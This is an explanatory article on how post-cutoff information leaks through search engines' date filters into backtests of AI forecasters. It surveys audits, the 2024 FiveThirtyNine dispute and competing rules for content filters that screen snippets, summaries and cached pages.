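# Detecting Post-Cutoff Information in Search Results: Content Filters for Snippets, Summaries and Cached Pages

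## Testing forecasters on past questions, and why later information must be kept out

An AI forecaster is a program, usually a large language model with a search tool, that gives probabilities for future events such as an election result, a drug approval or next month's inflation figure. Testing its accuracy means comparing those probabilities with what happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes the ideal procedure as asking about future events, collecting the forecasts, and scoring them once the outcomes are known. That can take months or years, which is too slow for a developer who wants to know this week whether a new model forecasts better than the old one.

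Most evaluators therefore use a retrospective evaluation, or backtest. They collect questions that have already resolved, pick a past cutoff date, and have the forecaster answer as if that date were today. The forecasts can be scored immediately because the answers are already known. Finance has long used the same method to test what a trading rule would have earned on past prices. *Backtesting with LLMs*, a post by FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasters, explains that human traders are not backtested because they cannot forget events such as the Brexit vote to show what they would have done beforehand. A language model can be backtested only because its training stopped at some date, so it knows little or nothing of later events until a search tool supplies that information.

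The method's one condition is that everything the forecaster sees must have been public before the cutoff date. The publication date matters, not the date of the event. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, illustrate this with the question of whether the first estimate of British economic growth in the second quarter of 2026 would exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter, with a cutoff of 1 July. The quarter had ended by then, but the Office for National Statistics did not release its estimate until 13 August, so the figure still had to be forecast. The forecaster may use an economist's prediction from June, but the August release would be a leak.

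### One question from opening to resolution

Suppose a storm closes a road bridge in January 2026, and on 2 March a forecasting site posts the question "Will the bridge reopen to cars by 30 June 2026?" Anyone who researches the question that day will find a report in which engineers expect repairs to last into July, news of a dispute between the city and its contractor, and a promise from the mayor to finish sooner. A careful forecaster weighs this evidence and gives a 30% chance that the bridge will reopen by the deadline. The repairs go well, the bridge reopens to cars on 19 June, and the site resolves the question as "yes" on 20 June, the question's resolution date.

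In November an evaluator puts the question to a language model whose training ended in January, with 2 March as the cutoff date. The model searches for the bridge and finds a local newspaper's article about the cost of repairs, published before the cutoff, on 20 February. But in July an editor changed the article's photo caption to "The bridge, which reopened on 19 June, carries 40,000 cars a day," so the model answers 98%.

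The forecaster looked up the answer instead of weighing the engineers' estimate against the mayor's promise. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) write that in such cases forecasting "reduces to information retrieval".

On the usual measure of accuracy, however, the lookup passes for skill. The Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast is the squared difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". For a set of questions, evaluators take the mean of these squares. Lower is better, and the two forecasts for the bridge come out as follows:

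- Without the caption: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49
- With the caption: (0.98 − 1)² = 0.0004

A perfect forecaster gets a Brier score of 0, and one who always says 50% gets 0.25. The score is strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they actually believe. Wang and colleagues convert it into a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), which gives 50 for a constant 50% forecast and 100 for perfect forecasts.

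The 0.49 does not prove the forecast was bad, since events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten. A forecaster's mean score is informative only over many questions, and only when compared with other forecasters' scores on the same questions. Paleka and colleagues show why the questions must be the same. Someone who knows only that a kind of event happens with frequency *b* can expect a score of *b*(1 − *b*). That is 0.25 for coin flips but 0.0475 for events that happen one time in twenty, so a set full of unlikely events makes every forecaster look better.

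There is little reason to expect leaks to raise all scores equally and leave the ranking intact. A system that runs forty searches has more chances to find the altered caption than one that runs two. Thorough research also improves forecasts legitimately. Among the eight models that Wang and colleagues tested with screened search results, those that read more pages per question gained more from searching (a rank correlation of 0.83). In a leaky test, an evaluator could not tell the two effects apart and might pick the wrong system.

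### Two routes, and what a search tool returns

Later information can reach a language model through its training, as parametric knowledge, or through its search tool, as retrieval. The usual precaution against the first is to ask only about events after the training data end, though developers' stated end dates are not fully reliable. The caption arrived through retrieval. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured the two separately on the related task of checking claims. They tested parametric knowledge by hiding the names in each claim and giving the model no evidence, and retrieval by comparing the model's accuracy with and without evidence published after the claim. A content filter works only on search results, so it cannot remove what the model learned in training.

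A search result also includes more than the page itself. Each provider's search tool returns some or all of the following for each hit.

| Part | What it is | For the bridge article |
|---|---|---|
| Title | The headline as the search engine displays it | "Bridge repair bill climbs again" |
| Address | The page's location on the web, sometimes with a date in it | A path that contains 2026/02/20 |
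| Date stamp | The date that the engine assigns to the page | 20 February 2026 |
| Snippet | A short extract, often chosen to fit the query | The photo caption, if the query was "bridge reopen" |
| Cached page | The provider's stored copy of the page's text | The whole article, with the July caption if the copy is recent |
| Summary | A few sentences about the page, written by the provider's own language model | "The bridge reopened in June after costly repairs." |

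Both dates in the table are correct, but neither reflects the July edit. The snippet and summary may be even newer, since the provider can produce them during the November search. Wang and colleagues never show the forecaster the search engine's titles, snippets and dates, because the engine generates them today and they can reflect later events. They fetch each page, screen its current text, and show an excerpt of what passes. Other evaluators show more of the raw result, so they need to check each part separately. A filter that checks only snippets will pass the bridge article whenever the snippet omits the caption, and the forecaster may then open the page and find it.

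### The dispute of 2024

The problem drew wide attention in September 2024, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, announced a "superhuman" forecasting bot named FiveThirtyNine, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The announcement, *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), reported a backtest on 177 questions from Metaculus, a site that pools many people's forecasts into a crowd forecast. The bot was 87.7% accurate and the crowd 87.0%. To keep the comparison fair, the team had limited the bot to articles published before a certain date.

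The announcement also appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong as *AI forecasting bots incoming*, where a reader tested the date limit. One of the team's example questions was whether Israel would attack Iran before 1 May 2024. The reader searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with the limit set to 1 October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022, but its text included updates from 19 April 2024. The bot's code also checked the date tags inside each page, but this page's tags gave 2022 too. The reader said this was the first query they tried.

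Danny Halawi, who had published his own study of AI forecasting that February, then ran the bot's code on 324 newer questions. The bot's Brier score was 0.195, worse than the crowd's 0.141. The two had been almost level on the original 177 questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, puts the bot at 0.0999, before a final statistical adjustment of its probabilities, and the crowd at 0.0952. Halawi also found that GPT-4o could name the person who had become Speaker of the US House at the end of October 2023. The team had assumed that the model's training data stopped that month, and one of the test questions was about the speakership. Later information may therefore have reached the bot through both its search results and its training data. The rerun does not show how much of the original result came from leaked pages, because the questions were different and the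 crowd also scored worse on them.

Leakage was only one of the objections to such claims. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* reviewed four papers, and admitted that the company would lose much of its business if they were right. It criticized one for relying on only 31 questions and another, which it otherwise praised, for a misleading title. It criticized the FiveThirtyNine paper for leakage, along with a study that compared crowd forecasts from 15 April 2024 with model forecasts made later, using only Google's date range to keep out newer information. The next year, Paleka and colleagues developed these complaints into a systematic critique, but conceded that they had no proof that the published results would fall if the tests were repaired. El Lahib and colleagues supplied the missing count of leaks in 2026, finding that Google's date filter let through at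 least one page with a major leak for 71% of their questions.

### Live evaluation

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) prevents answers from leaking by using only questions that nobody can answer yet. Every two weeks, its organisers release 1,000 questions drawn from prediction markets, forecasting sites and public data series. Developers have 24 hours to submit forecasts, and their systems may search the web freely. *FutureX* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to AI agents and adds new questions daily.

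Live benchmarks are slow. A system submitted to ForecastBench waits 50 days for a place on the main leaderboard, and some of its questions will not resolve for ten years. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes this slow feedback as the main constraint on live benchmarks, because each attempted improvement takes days or weeks to test. Systems that enter in different months are also harder to compare, because they answer different questions. However, Karger and colleagues note that a fixed set of resolved questions is useful only for a short time, since each new generation of models has trained on later data, which eventually includes the outcomes.

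Live tests have since answered the question that started the dispute, which backtests could not do. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. It extrapolated the human results from forecasts last collected in 2024. Metaculus compares people and bots on the same current questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that its team of ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. The bots have caught up or nearly so, but the live tournaments of 2024 and early 2025 do not support the idea that they had done so when FiveThirtyNine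 appeared.

Developers still need backtests, because someone who wants to try ten search strategies cannot wait 50 days for each. *AI forecasting in 2026* questions claims of parity that rest on backtests, but recommends backtesting with a strict cutoff as a development tool. It notes that several bots built this way later did well in live contests.

### Other tasks with the same need

Fact-checking works the same way, with the date of the claim as the cutoff. Lu and Setiawan recall that Facebook removed posts saying that COVID-19 was man-made, then began to allow them again in May 2021. The evidence about the claim had changed, so a program that judges it as of April 2020 should see only what a fact-checker could have read then. On AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims with evidence from the web, they found that a model was 6.3 percentage points more accurate with all the evidence than with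 only the items they could date to before the claim. They attribute 3.1 of those points to hindsight itself. Much of the rest probably arose because they had to discard pages without a usable date, which left the model with little evidence. On a second collection, where little of the evidence was newer than the claims, the difference was negligible.

In finance, later information can enter a test through revised figures. Enron heavily revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and Paleka and colleagues point out that many databases no longer carry the original figures, so a trading rule tested on data from 2000 may use numbers that no investor had at the time. El Lahib and colleagues add timeline summarization, in which a program condenses news coverage into a dated sequence of events.

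Researchers in these fields have often used the same remedy as the forecasters. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) criticises an earlier dataset for admitting evidence from after the claim. To prevent this, it adds "before:" and a date to each search query, and so relies on the search engine to filter out later evidence.

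## Why a search engine's date filter lets later information through

When a researcher adds "before:2026-03-02" to a query, Google compares that date with the one it has already assigned to each address. The bridge article's assigned date is 20 February, so the article passes the filter with its July caption included. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* describes the assigned date as heuristic, derived by the engine from some combination of the page's creation, its first indexing and the dates in its text. Each address has only one such date, which may differ from the day someone wrote the sentence that reveals the answer.

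### How search engines date a page

Web pages don't reliably record when their text was written, so a search engine has to estimate the date. Google asks site owners to print a clearly labelled date on each page and to include the publication and last-modified dates in machine-readable fields. It weighs several signals because, it says, all of them "can be prone to issues". If search results still show the wrong date, Google suggests removing other dates from the page, which implies that the estimate sometimes comes from a date unrelated to publication.

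Google is also inconsistent about what the date means. It tells searchers that "before:" finds documents "last updated before a particular date", but it tells site owners that it estimates when a page was "published or significantly updated". In a third explanation, quoted in Search Engine Land's *How to search Google by date with before*, Google mentions only when results were published.

A backtest depends on which date the filter uses. If it uses the publication date, an article published before the cutoff passes with all its later edits. If it uses the date of the last significant update, an article rewritten after the cutoff should be excluded, but the bridge article probably would not be, because one new photo caption is a trivial change to a story about repair costs, even though it settles the forecasting question. The engine also can't act on an update until the site's owner reports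 it or the engine's crawler, the program that visits and copies pages, finds it.

Google has only ever presented its dates for pages as estimates. It has let people filter results by date since 2009, and it launched the "before:" and "after:" search operators in beta on 9 April 2019. Search Engine Roundtable (2019), a search industry news site, reported Google's warning that users "might find dates that are incorrect or imprecise". In the same announcement, Google removed the option to sort ordinary web results by date but kept it for news, where it had more confidence in the dates.

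The operators were still in beta six years later, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google before* (2025). Danny Sullivan, then Google's public liaison for search, explained that dating pages remained hard because site owners have no standard way to mark a publication or republication date, some give no date at all, and some update an old page without saying so.

Developers of AI forecasters often buy search results through an API. Brave, Tavily and Valyu all sell this service, and each defines its date option differently.

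| Provider | Option | Date that decides |
|---|---|---|
| Google | before: | When the document was "last updated" |
| Brave | freshness | When Brave "discovered" the result |
| Tavily | end_date | The "publish date or last updated date" |
| Valyu | end_date | The publication date |

Brave applies its rule to web pages as well as to news. If "discovered" means the day Brave's crawler first found a page, then a page discovered in 2021 existed in 2021, whatever date its owner prints on it. The filter would then exclude backdated pages, but it would still let through pages that have changed since Brave found them.

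Tavily added its date-range option in July 2025. Tavily's *Changelog* (2025) says that setting both a start and an end date gives results "strictly from this time range". The company's technical reference doesn't specify which date the filter uses when a page has both a publication date and a later update.

Of the three, Valyu is the most open about this problem, warning customers that a page published before the cutoff "can still have been re-crawled since, and carry text written after it". For backtests, which test a model against history, it offers a separate mode that looks for a copy captured within the chosen period. If no such copy exists, the mode returns the live page by default, so Valyu advises customers running backtests to turn that fallback off.

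Even when a page's date is correct, a filter can let through information from just after the cutoff. Valyu's ordinary filter includes the whole end date, so a forecaster meant to be working on the morning of an election could receive that night's results. When a user complained in 2019 about Google results from outside the chosen range, Sullivan suggested that time zones might be the cause. Setting the filter a day early avoids both problems, but it doesn't exclude pages that changed months or years after they first appeared.

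### How later text ends up behind an old date

The simplest case is a page that its owner keeps up to date. El Lahib and colleagues give the example of a question, opened on 11 November 2021, about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. With the date filter set to that day, the search returned a database of North Korean missile launches from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS first published the page in 2017 and had since added launches up to 2023. A filter that used the true date of the last update would have excluded it.

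Reference pages like this one are hard to do without. A forecaster who wants to know how often North Korea tests such missiles needs a list of past launches, and the organisations with the best lists tend to keep them current. The pages most useful for estimating how often something happens are therefore among the most likely to leak later information.

A page can also leak later information when its article hasn't changed. For the same missile question, the search returned a 2016 article about nuclear deterrence in East Asia from the Cipher Brief, a security news site. The article contained nothing from after the cutoff, but an extract in the related-articles box beside it answered the question by describing a missile launch in December 2023. Paleka and colleagues note that comments and advertisements on a page also reflect the present.

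Here the search engine's date was correct, since the article was from 2016. The evaluator could discard the page, but would lose an article that any forecaster could have read in 2021. Wang and colleagues have their screening model remove such boxes first and judge only the remaining text, so that a new headline in the margin does not lead it to reject an old article.

Sometimes the date on the page is wrong. Another question, which opened on 18 November 2021, asked whether an additional country would join NATO before 2024. The search returned a Council on Foreign Relations page whose URL identifies it as a tracker of candidates in the 2020 US election. The page was marked as last updated in 2020, but its text included Finland's accession to NATO in 2023 and facts from 2024.

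Fetching each page and checking the date its owner gives does not catch stale dates like this. The FiveThirtyNine bot ran this check in 2024, and the page about Israel and Iran passed it. Comparing the engine's date with the page's date may not provide an independent check either, because the engine bases its estimate partly on the date given on the page.

The engine's date can also be wrong when the page's address contains a more accurate one. For a question about a war between the United States and Iran, with a cutoff of 7 October 2021, the search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict between the two countries. The timeline ran to 2025 and listed no war, which revealed that none had happened by then. Its address contains "2025/06", so a simple rule that rejects addresses with a date after the cutoff would have removed it, though few of the other leaks described here would be as easy to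 catch.

An edited page and a misdated one can look the same in search results. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors, and limited the results to January to September 2024. One result was dated 14 January 2024 but highlighted the organisation's Nobel Peace Prize, which was not announced until October. Somebody may have updated a page from January, or the search engine may have misdated a newer one, but the forecaster learns of the prize in either case.

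Pages with rolling data are harder still, because no single date can describe their contents. *Agentic Time Machine* cites Yahoo Finance's page of Apple's past share prices. The page's address never changes and its indexed date is old, but its table of daily prices extends to whatever day the reader asks about. If the question is how high Apple's shares will rise on a given day, the table may show the answer, and the search engine may copy that row into the snippet. League tables and pages of exchange rates have the same problem.

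A forecaster can come across the answer without looking for it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, gives the example of a forecaster asked to judge, as of July 2024, whether Alphabet's share price will reach $190 by December. A query such as "Google stock price analysis" could return an article that states the outcome, even if the search provider has been told to return nothing published after July.

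Finally, the search provider may copy or describe a page long after the page's official date. Tavily's default setting returns one machine-written summary per URL, while its "advanced" setting returns up to three verbatim extracts of at most 500 characters each. Customers can also request the page's full text, or a short answer to the query written by a language model. The date filter selects which URLs appear in the results, but it doesn't restore any of this text to an earlier version.

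An old copy, however, can prevent a leak. A provider that last visited the bridge article in May would return the original caption, and the forecaster would learn nothing about June. Whether an address leaks depends on when the provider last visited it, so the same query can leak in some weeks but not others. Two evaluators who use the same questions, cutoff dates and filter settings may therefore be running different tests.

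Some providers also sell live data. Brave's *Service APIs* lists current share prices, weather reports and sports scores as an optional addition to the company's search results. An evaluator should leave these off in a backtest, because they have no past version.

### How often it happens

El Lahib and colleagues audited Google and DuckDuckGo using 393 Metaculus tournament questions that resolved between 2021 and 2025. They set each cutoff at the date the question opened.

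A language model read each question's title and background and wrote 10 to 20 search queries, with instructions to keep them short and approach the topic from a different angle each time. The team ran the queries with Google's "before:" operator and DuckDuckGo's date range, collected about 100 different URLs per question from each engine, and downloaded the pages' current text. DuckDuckGo returned usable results for 389 of the questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b model then compared each page with the question, its answer and the cutoff date, and graded the leak from 0 to 4.

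| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with any information from after the cutoff | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least a weak hint on some page | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Questions with a major leak on some page | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with the answer itself on some page | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The figure of about a third of all pages covers anything that was not public before the cutoff, and much of that is useless to a forecaster. For example, a copyright notice with a newer year counts as later information but gets a grade of 0.

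The percentages of questions with leaks are high partly because Google returned an average of 99 pages per question, and any one of them could reveal the answer. If every page had the same independent chance *q* of revealing it, the chance that at least one of *n* pages did so would be 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With 99 pages, a *q* of about 0.5% is enough to produce the observed 41.0%. Real leaks cluster on certain questions, so the true share of pages that reveal the answer must be somewhat higher, but such pages can still be rare. Among 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 that had at least one such page, the average number was 2.6.

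A forecaster that opened ten of a hundred pages at random would open one of those 2.6 pages roughly a quarter of the time. The rate is probably higher in practice, because forecasters open the pages whose titles and snippets bear most directly on the question, and a page that reports the outcome is likely to be among them. The audit measured what the search engines made available, so the leakage in an actual forecast also depends on how much the system reads and how it chooses pages.

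The share of pages with later information was lower for recent cutoff dates:

| Year of cutoff | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 46.3% | 47.1% |
| 2022 | 46.5% | 48.0% |
| 2023 | 34.5% | 31.4% |
| 2025 | 26.6% | 27.7% |

The set contained no questions that opened in 2024. El Lahib and colleagues attribute the fall to the time pages had to change, since a page returned for a 2021 cutoff had at least three more years to acquire updates than one returned for 2025. This explanation fits the mechanisms, and the results for the two engines are close. However, the comparison is not controlled, because each year has its own questions and pages on some subjects are updated more regularly than others. The overall figure of a third is also weighted towards recent questions, which had less leakage, because more than half of the pages came from 2025 questions. Weighting the four years equally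 would raise it to about 39% for both engines.

Choosing recent questions reduces the problem but does not remove it. Wang and colleagues searched for pages dated before 1 July 2026 in a study that appeared that October, a much shorter gap. Their screening model still withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages that had passed the search engine's date limit. That percentage is not directly comparable with the audit's because it includes pages whose timing was unclear and excludes pages whose only newer content was in a removable box.

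El Lahib and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their audit. It covers two search engines and questions from one forecasting site, and it relies on a language model's grades, which the team checked against human judgments on 134 pages. The team also used only parts of long pages. They split any page of more than 7,680 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) into pieces of 256 tokens and kept at most 30, chosen for relevance and variety, so they would not have counted a leak in a discarded piece.

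Which pages count as leaks also depends on the cutoff date. The cutoff here was the day each question opened, so everything that happened while the question was open counted as later information. If an evaluator asked for a forecast halfway through that period instead, some of the same pages would no longer be leaks. Despite these caveats, the date filter is far from adequate as the only safeguard. Even if half of the apparent answers on Google were grading errors, about one question in five would still have had its answer among the results.

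### Why evaluators still use one

A search with no date limit would be far worse. News of the outcome is usually the most prominent thing on the web about a resolved question, and *Agentic Time Machine* found that agents with unrestricted access could often look up the answer. El Lahib and colleagues did not run the same queries without a date filter, so it is unknown how much of this material the filter removes. But about two thirds of the pages that passed the filters contained nothing from after the cutoff, as a backtest requires.

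The date filter also leaves room in the results for pages from before the cutoff. Search providers limit the number of results they return, and Tavily and Brave's web search both return at most 20 per request. Without a date limit, reports of the bridge's reopening could take up most of those places. A content filter would then have to discard them, leaving the forecaster with a handful of pages or none. Wang and colleagues do not replace the pages that their reviewer withholds, so each withheld page leaves the forecaster with one fewer result.

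A date limit also reduces the number of pages that a language model has to read. The limit is just one more setting in a search request, whereas a content filter needs the model to read every page. Wang and colleagues' study had 302,561 pages, or about 130 for each forecast, even after the date limit had narrowed the candidates.

The date filter also makes the content filter's mistakes less damaging. Suppose that, with the date filter on, 33 of 100 results contain later information and the content filter catches 90% of them. About three leaks get through, alongside up to 67 clean pages. If 70 of the 100 results contained later information with the date filter off, the content filter would still catch 90% of them, but seven leaks would get through, alongside at most 30 clean pages. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which tests a forecasting agent on past questions,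 states that cutoff filters reduce the risk of leakage but cannot eliminate it.

Date filters can also exclude information that was available before the cutoff. If the newspaper had published the engineers' estimate in January and corrected a misspelt name in April, the search engine might date the article to April, and a filter set to 2 March would then exclude it. The content filter cannot correct this error, because it never receives the page. The audit covered only pages that the search engines returned, so it does not measure how much legitimate evidence is lost this way.

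## What counts as a leak

An evaluator who wants a language model to catch what the date filter misses has to tell it what to remove, and "anything from after the cutoff" is not precise enough. Suppose the local newspaper wrote in February 2026 that voters would choose a new mayor on 14 June. That date is more than three months after the cutoff of 2 March, but anyone researching the bridge on the cutoff date could have read the sentence. Published rules differ on whether to keep such a sentence, so two evaluators with the same model and the same search results can get different evidence.

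### The earliest public date

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, define a leak through the date on which a claim first became public. They write *K*(*t*) for everything that is public knowledge at time *t*, and assume that whatever is public at one time remains public later. For a single factual claim *c*, they define:

τ(*c*) = the earliest time *t* at which *K*(*t*) contains *c*, or *c* follows from *K*(*t*)

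A claim *c* is a leak if τ(*c*) is later than the cutoff date. With a cutoff of 2 March, the claim that the bridge reopened on 19 June is a leak, because its τ is 19 June. The claim that engineers expect repairs to last into July is not a leak, even though it concerns July, because its τ is the day in early 2026 when the newspaper reported their estimate. Timeless truths, such as the formula for the Brier score, have a τ of minus infinity. The words "follows from" cover claims that nobody needed to publish, such as the claim that 30 June 2026 is a Tuesday, which any calendar shows.

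The definition also covers events that happened before the cutoff but were kept secret until after it. If a journalist revealed in May that the contractor had finished the hardest repairs on 25 February, the claim would be a leak, although the event came before the cutoff. In their audit instructions, El Lahib and colleagues explicitly count a later disclosure of an earlier secret as later information.

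Filters usually judge whole snippets or pages, which contain many claims. The natural extension is to count a page as a leak if any of its claims is one, so an old article becomes a leak if a single new photo caption contains post-cutoff information.

By this formula, something that became public on the cutoff date is not a leak. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for backtests on multiple-choice questions, also allows material from the cutoff date, which it sets one day before the recorded resolution date. One of its questions asked for the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix. The recorded resolution date was 8 June, so the cutoff was 7 June, but a race report from 7 June already named the three drivers. One of the models found the report and answered correctly in all three attempts. The report was not a leak under the rule, so even a perfect leak filter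 would have let it through. The fault was in the question, because its answer was public by the cutoff date.

### Signs that stand in for the date

Nobody can look up τ directly, because that would require searching everything ever published, as it stood at the time. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* starts from the same ideal of keeping only search results that a forecaster could have retrieved at the cutoff with the same content. It calls a direct check impractical and looks for signs of leakage instead.

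Zhang and colleagues estimate τ one claim at a time. A language model sorts the claims into nine types, and the type determines which date matters. A company's revenue counts as public from the day the company released the figure, not from the end of the financial year. A comparison of two companies takes the later source date. Definitions are always safe, while the outcome of the question and its consequences are always leaks. For most other claims, a model checks whether the stated date is plausible, and if it is not, a web search is used to look for the earliest reliable date. A vague date is treated as the latest day it could mean, so "2023" becomes 31 December 2023.

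The check uses outside sources because a claim can carry the wrong date. One forecasting question, with a cutoff of 1 September 2018, was whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for his tweet about buying out Tesla. A language model supported its forecast with three claims about his settlement with the US securities regulator, which it dated to late August. The check dated all three to 29 September, four weeks after the cutoff.

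But using outside sources to date facts brings back the problems of the date filter. If the search misses the earliest report of a fact, the estimated date is too late, and a fact from before the cutoff can be mistaken for a leak. An edited page that still carries its original date makes the estimate too early, so the filter can miss a leak.

A filter that has to screen every search result can usually use only the dates attached to the result, the dates and events in the text, and the text's wording. For example, "won" implies that the event had happened when the text was written, while "is expected to win" implies that it had not. If the evaluator supplies the question's answer, the filter can look for that too.

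### Four working rules

Ma and colleagues use the strictest of the four rules compared here. Their filter drops any result that mentions a realised event, a scheduled event or speculation tied to a time after the cutoff. It also drops uncertain cases. The model must judge the supplied text without relying on its own knowledge of what happened. It receives the cutoff date and the result's title, address, publication date and text, but neither the question nor the answer. The filter therefore does not have to judge relevance, but it drops calendars and predictions that any forecaster could have used.

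The same team used a looser criterion when they audited the results their filter had let through. They counted a result as a leak only if it reported something that had actually happened after the cutoff, and they accepted schedules, predictions and speculation. Their published rate of remaining leaks uses this criterion, so it would probably be higher under the filter's own rule.

The audit also differs from the ideal definition because its reviewers judge when the event happened, not when it became public. Reviewers who applied this criterion literally might not count the British growth figure released in August 2026 as a leak, since the quarter it covers ended before the 1 July cutoff.

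The filter in *Agentic Time Machine* drops any result that states or strongly implies the answer, whatever its date, and any result with a time signal later than the cutoff, whatever its content. Taken literally, the second rule would remove an announcement of a June election when the cutoff falls before June. However, the instructions to the model allow background, previews and speculation from before the cutoff, provided that these do not resolve the question. When the filter reads a full page, it treats a missing or uncertain date as safe, whereas Ma and colleagues drop doubtful cases.

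El Lahib and colleagues needed to measure leaks rather than remove them, so they graded each page by how much its post-cutoff information would help a forecaster. They anchored the scale with an invented question, whether countries X and Y would both ratify treaty Z by 2024, with a cutoff of 15 January 2021.

| Grade | Later information on the page | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, or irrelevant to the question | A copyright notice for 2024 |
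| 1 | On the topic, but no help | The treaty's secretariat renamed a working group in 2024 |
| 2 | A vague hint | X joined a related initiative in 2023 |
| 3 | Strong evidence, or the answer to one part | X's parliament introduced a ratification bill in 2023 |
| 4 | The answer | The official registry lists X as ratifying in 2023 and says that Y is not eligible |

A page gets the highest grade earned by any of its post-cutoff information. In the audit of Google and DuckDuckGo, a "major leak" meant a grade of 3 or 4. The absence of information can count as evidence only if the source is clearly comprehensive, and it never earns more than a 3. For example, a complete list of ratifications up to 2024 that omits Y gets a 3. The CNN timeline that ran to 2025 and listed no war between the United States and Iran is also capped at 3. The audit's count of pages with "the answer itself" therefore excludes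 such cases.

An evaluator could turn the scale into a filter by choosing a threshold, for example by dropping every page graded 2 or higher. The model would then need the question, and this version of the instructions also gives it the answer.

### The same snippets under each rule

The following invented snippets all come from pages that the search engine dates to February 2026. The question is still whether the bridge will reopen to cars by 30 June, the cutoff is 2 March, and the answer is yes. The published rules do not settle every case, so some verdicts are a matter of interpretation.

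| Snippet | Ideal definition | Ma and colleagues, filter | Ma and colleagues, audit | *Agentic Time Machine* | El Lahib and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Voters will choose a new mayor on 14 June 2026." | Clean | Drop | Clean | Keep | 0 |
| "Engineers expect repairs to last into July." | Clean | Drop | Clean | Keep | 0 |
| "The mayor promised that cars would cross again by mid-June." | Clean | Drop | Clean | Probably drop | 0 |
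| "Weather in June 2026: average high 22°C, nine days of rain." | Clean | Probably drop | Clean | Unclear | 0 |
| "Read next: City traffic update, 30 April 2026" | Leak | Drop | Unclear | Drop | 0 |
| "On 8 May 2026 the city's football club won the cup." | Leak | Drop | Leak | Drop | 0 |
| "Drivers got their bridge back in time for midsummer." | Leak | Probably keep | Probably clean | Drop | 4 |
| "The bridge, which reopened on 19 June, carries 40,000 cars a day." | Leak | Drop | Leak | Drop | 4 |

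All the rules catch the caption. They differ most on statements about the future and on later facts unrelated to the question. The football result is later information, but it doesn't help forecast the bridge's reopening. A filter that drops it also loses the rest of the search result, which may include the engineers' estimate. Keeping the football result is harmless for this question, but not for one about the cup.

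*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes real cases like the weather page and the link title. In the first, a page about typical weather in Dijon mentioned June 2025, when the cutoff was in March of that year. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the model used as the filter, classified the page as a leak, while xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, the model used for a later check, classified it as a general description of the climate. The two also disagreed about an August 2024 update on the conflict in Ethiopia, which contained a link titled "Ethiopia situation update (30 April 2025)". The date in that title was three days after the cutoff. Gemini kept the page, and Grok classified it as a leak.

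The paper agrees with Grok on Dijon and with Gemini on Ethiopia because it distinguishes dates of specific observed events from general or scheduled references. That distinction works well for the Dijon weather page, but the Ethiopia link title is harder to judge. Grok's position was defensible under the ideal definition, since nobody could have seen a link to that update before it existed. The title reveals almost nothing about the conflict, but it proves that part of the page is newer than the cutoff, which is a reason to read the rest more carefully.

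The midsummer snippet shows the drawback of withholding the question from the filter. Without information about the January closure, a model has no basis for reading "midsummer" as June 2026, especially on a page dated February. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can miss claims whose timing is only implicit. A filter given the question and answer would recognise the outcome.

But a filter that is given the answer may discard legitimate evidence because it points to that answer, an objection Ma and colleagues raise against *Agentic Time Machine*. In the table, such a filter keeps the engineers' pessimistic estimate and probably drops the mayor's promise, only because the mayor turned out to be right. The forecaster is then left with evidence for the wrong answer and may do worse than a careful person would have done in March. The stricter rule drops both statements, so it at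 least favours neither side.

This happened with a real question, on whether the film *Bugonia* would be nominated for the Best Picture Oscar. Two days before the announcement, *Variety* predicted that it would, and the filter blocked the article for "strongly implying it will be nominated". *Agentic Time Machine* calls this a hard case and defends the cautious choice because the forecaster later found similar predictions elsewhere. But the same rule could have removed those too, and the more confident and accurate a prediction is, the more likely it is to look like the answer.

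### How well a model applies the severity scale

A model must also be able to apply a rule consistently. El Lahib and colleagues compared grades from gpt-oss-120b, which they used for their audit, with human grades for 134 pages, including at least 19 at each grade. Two people graded separate parts of the set, then reviewed each other's work and settled disagreements by discussion.

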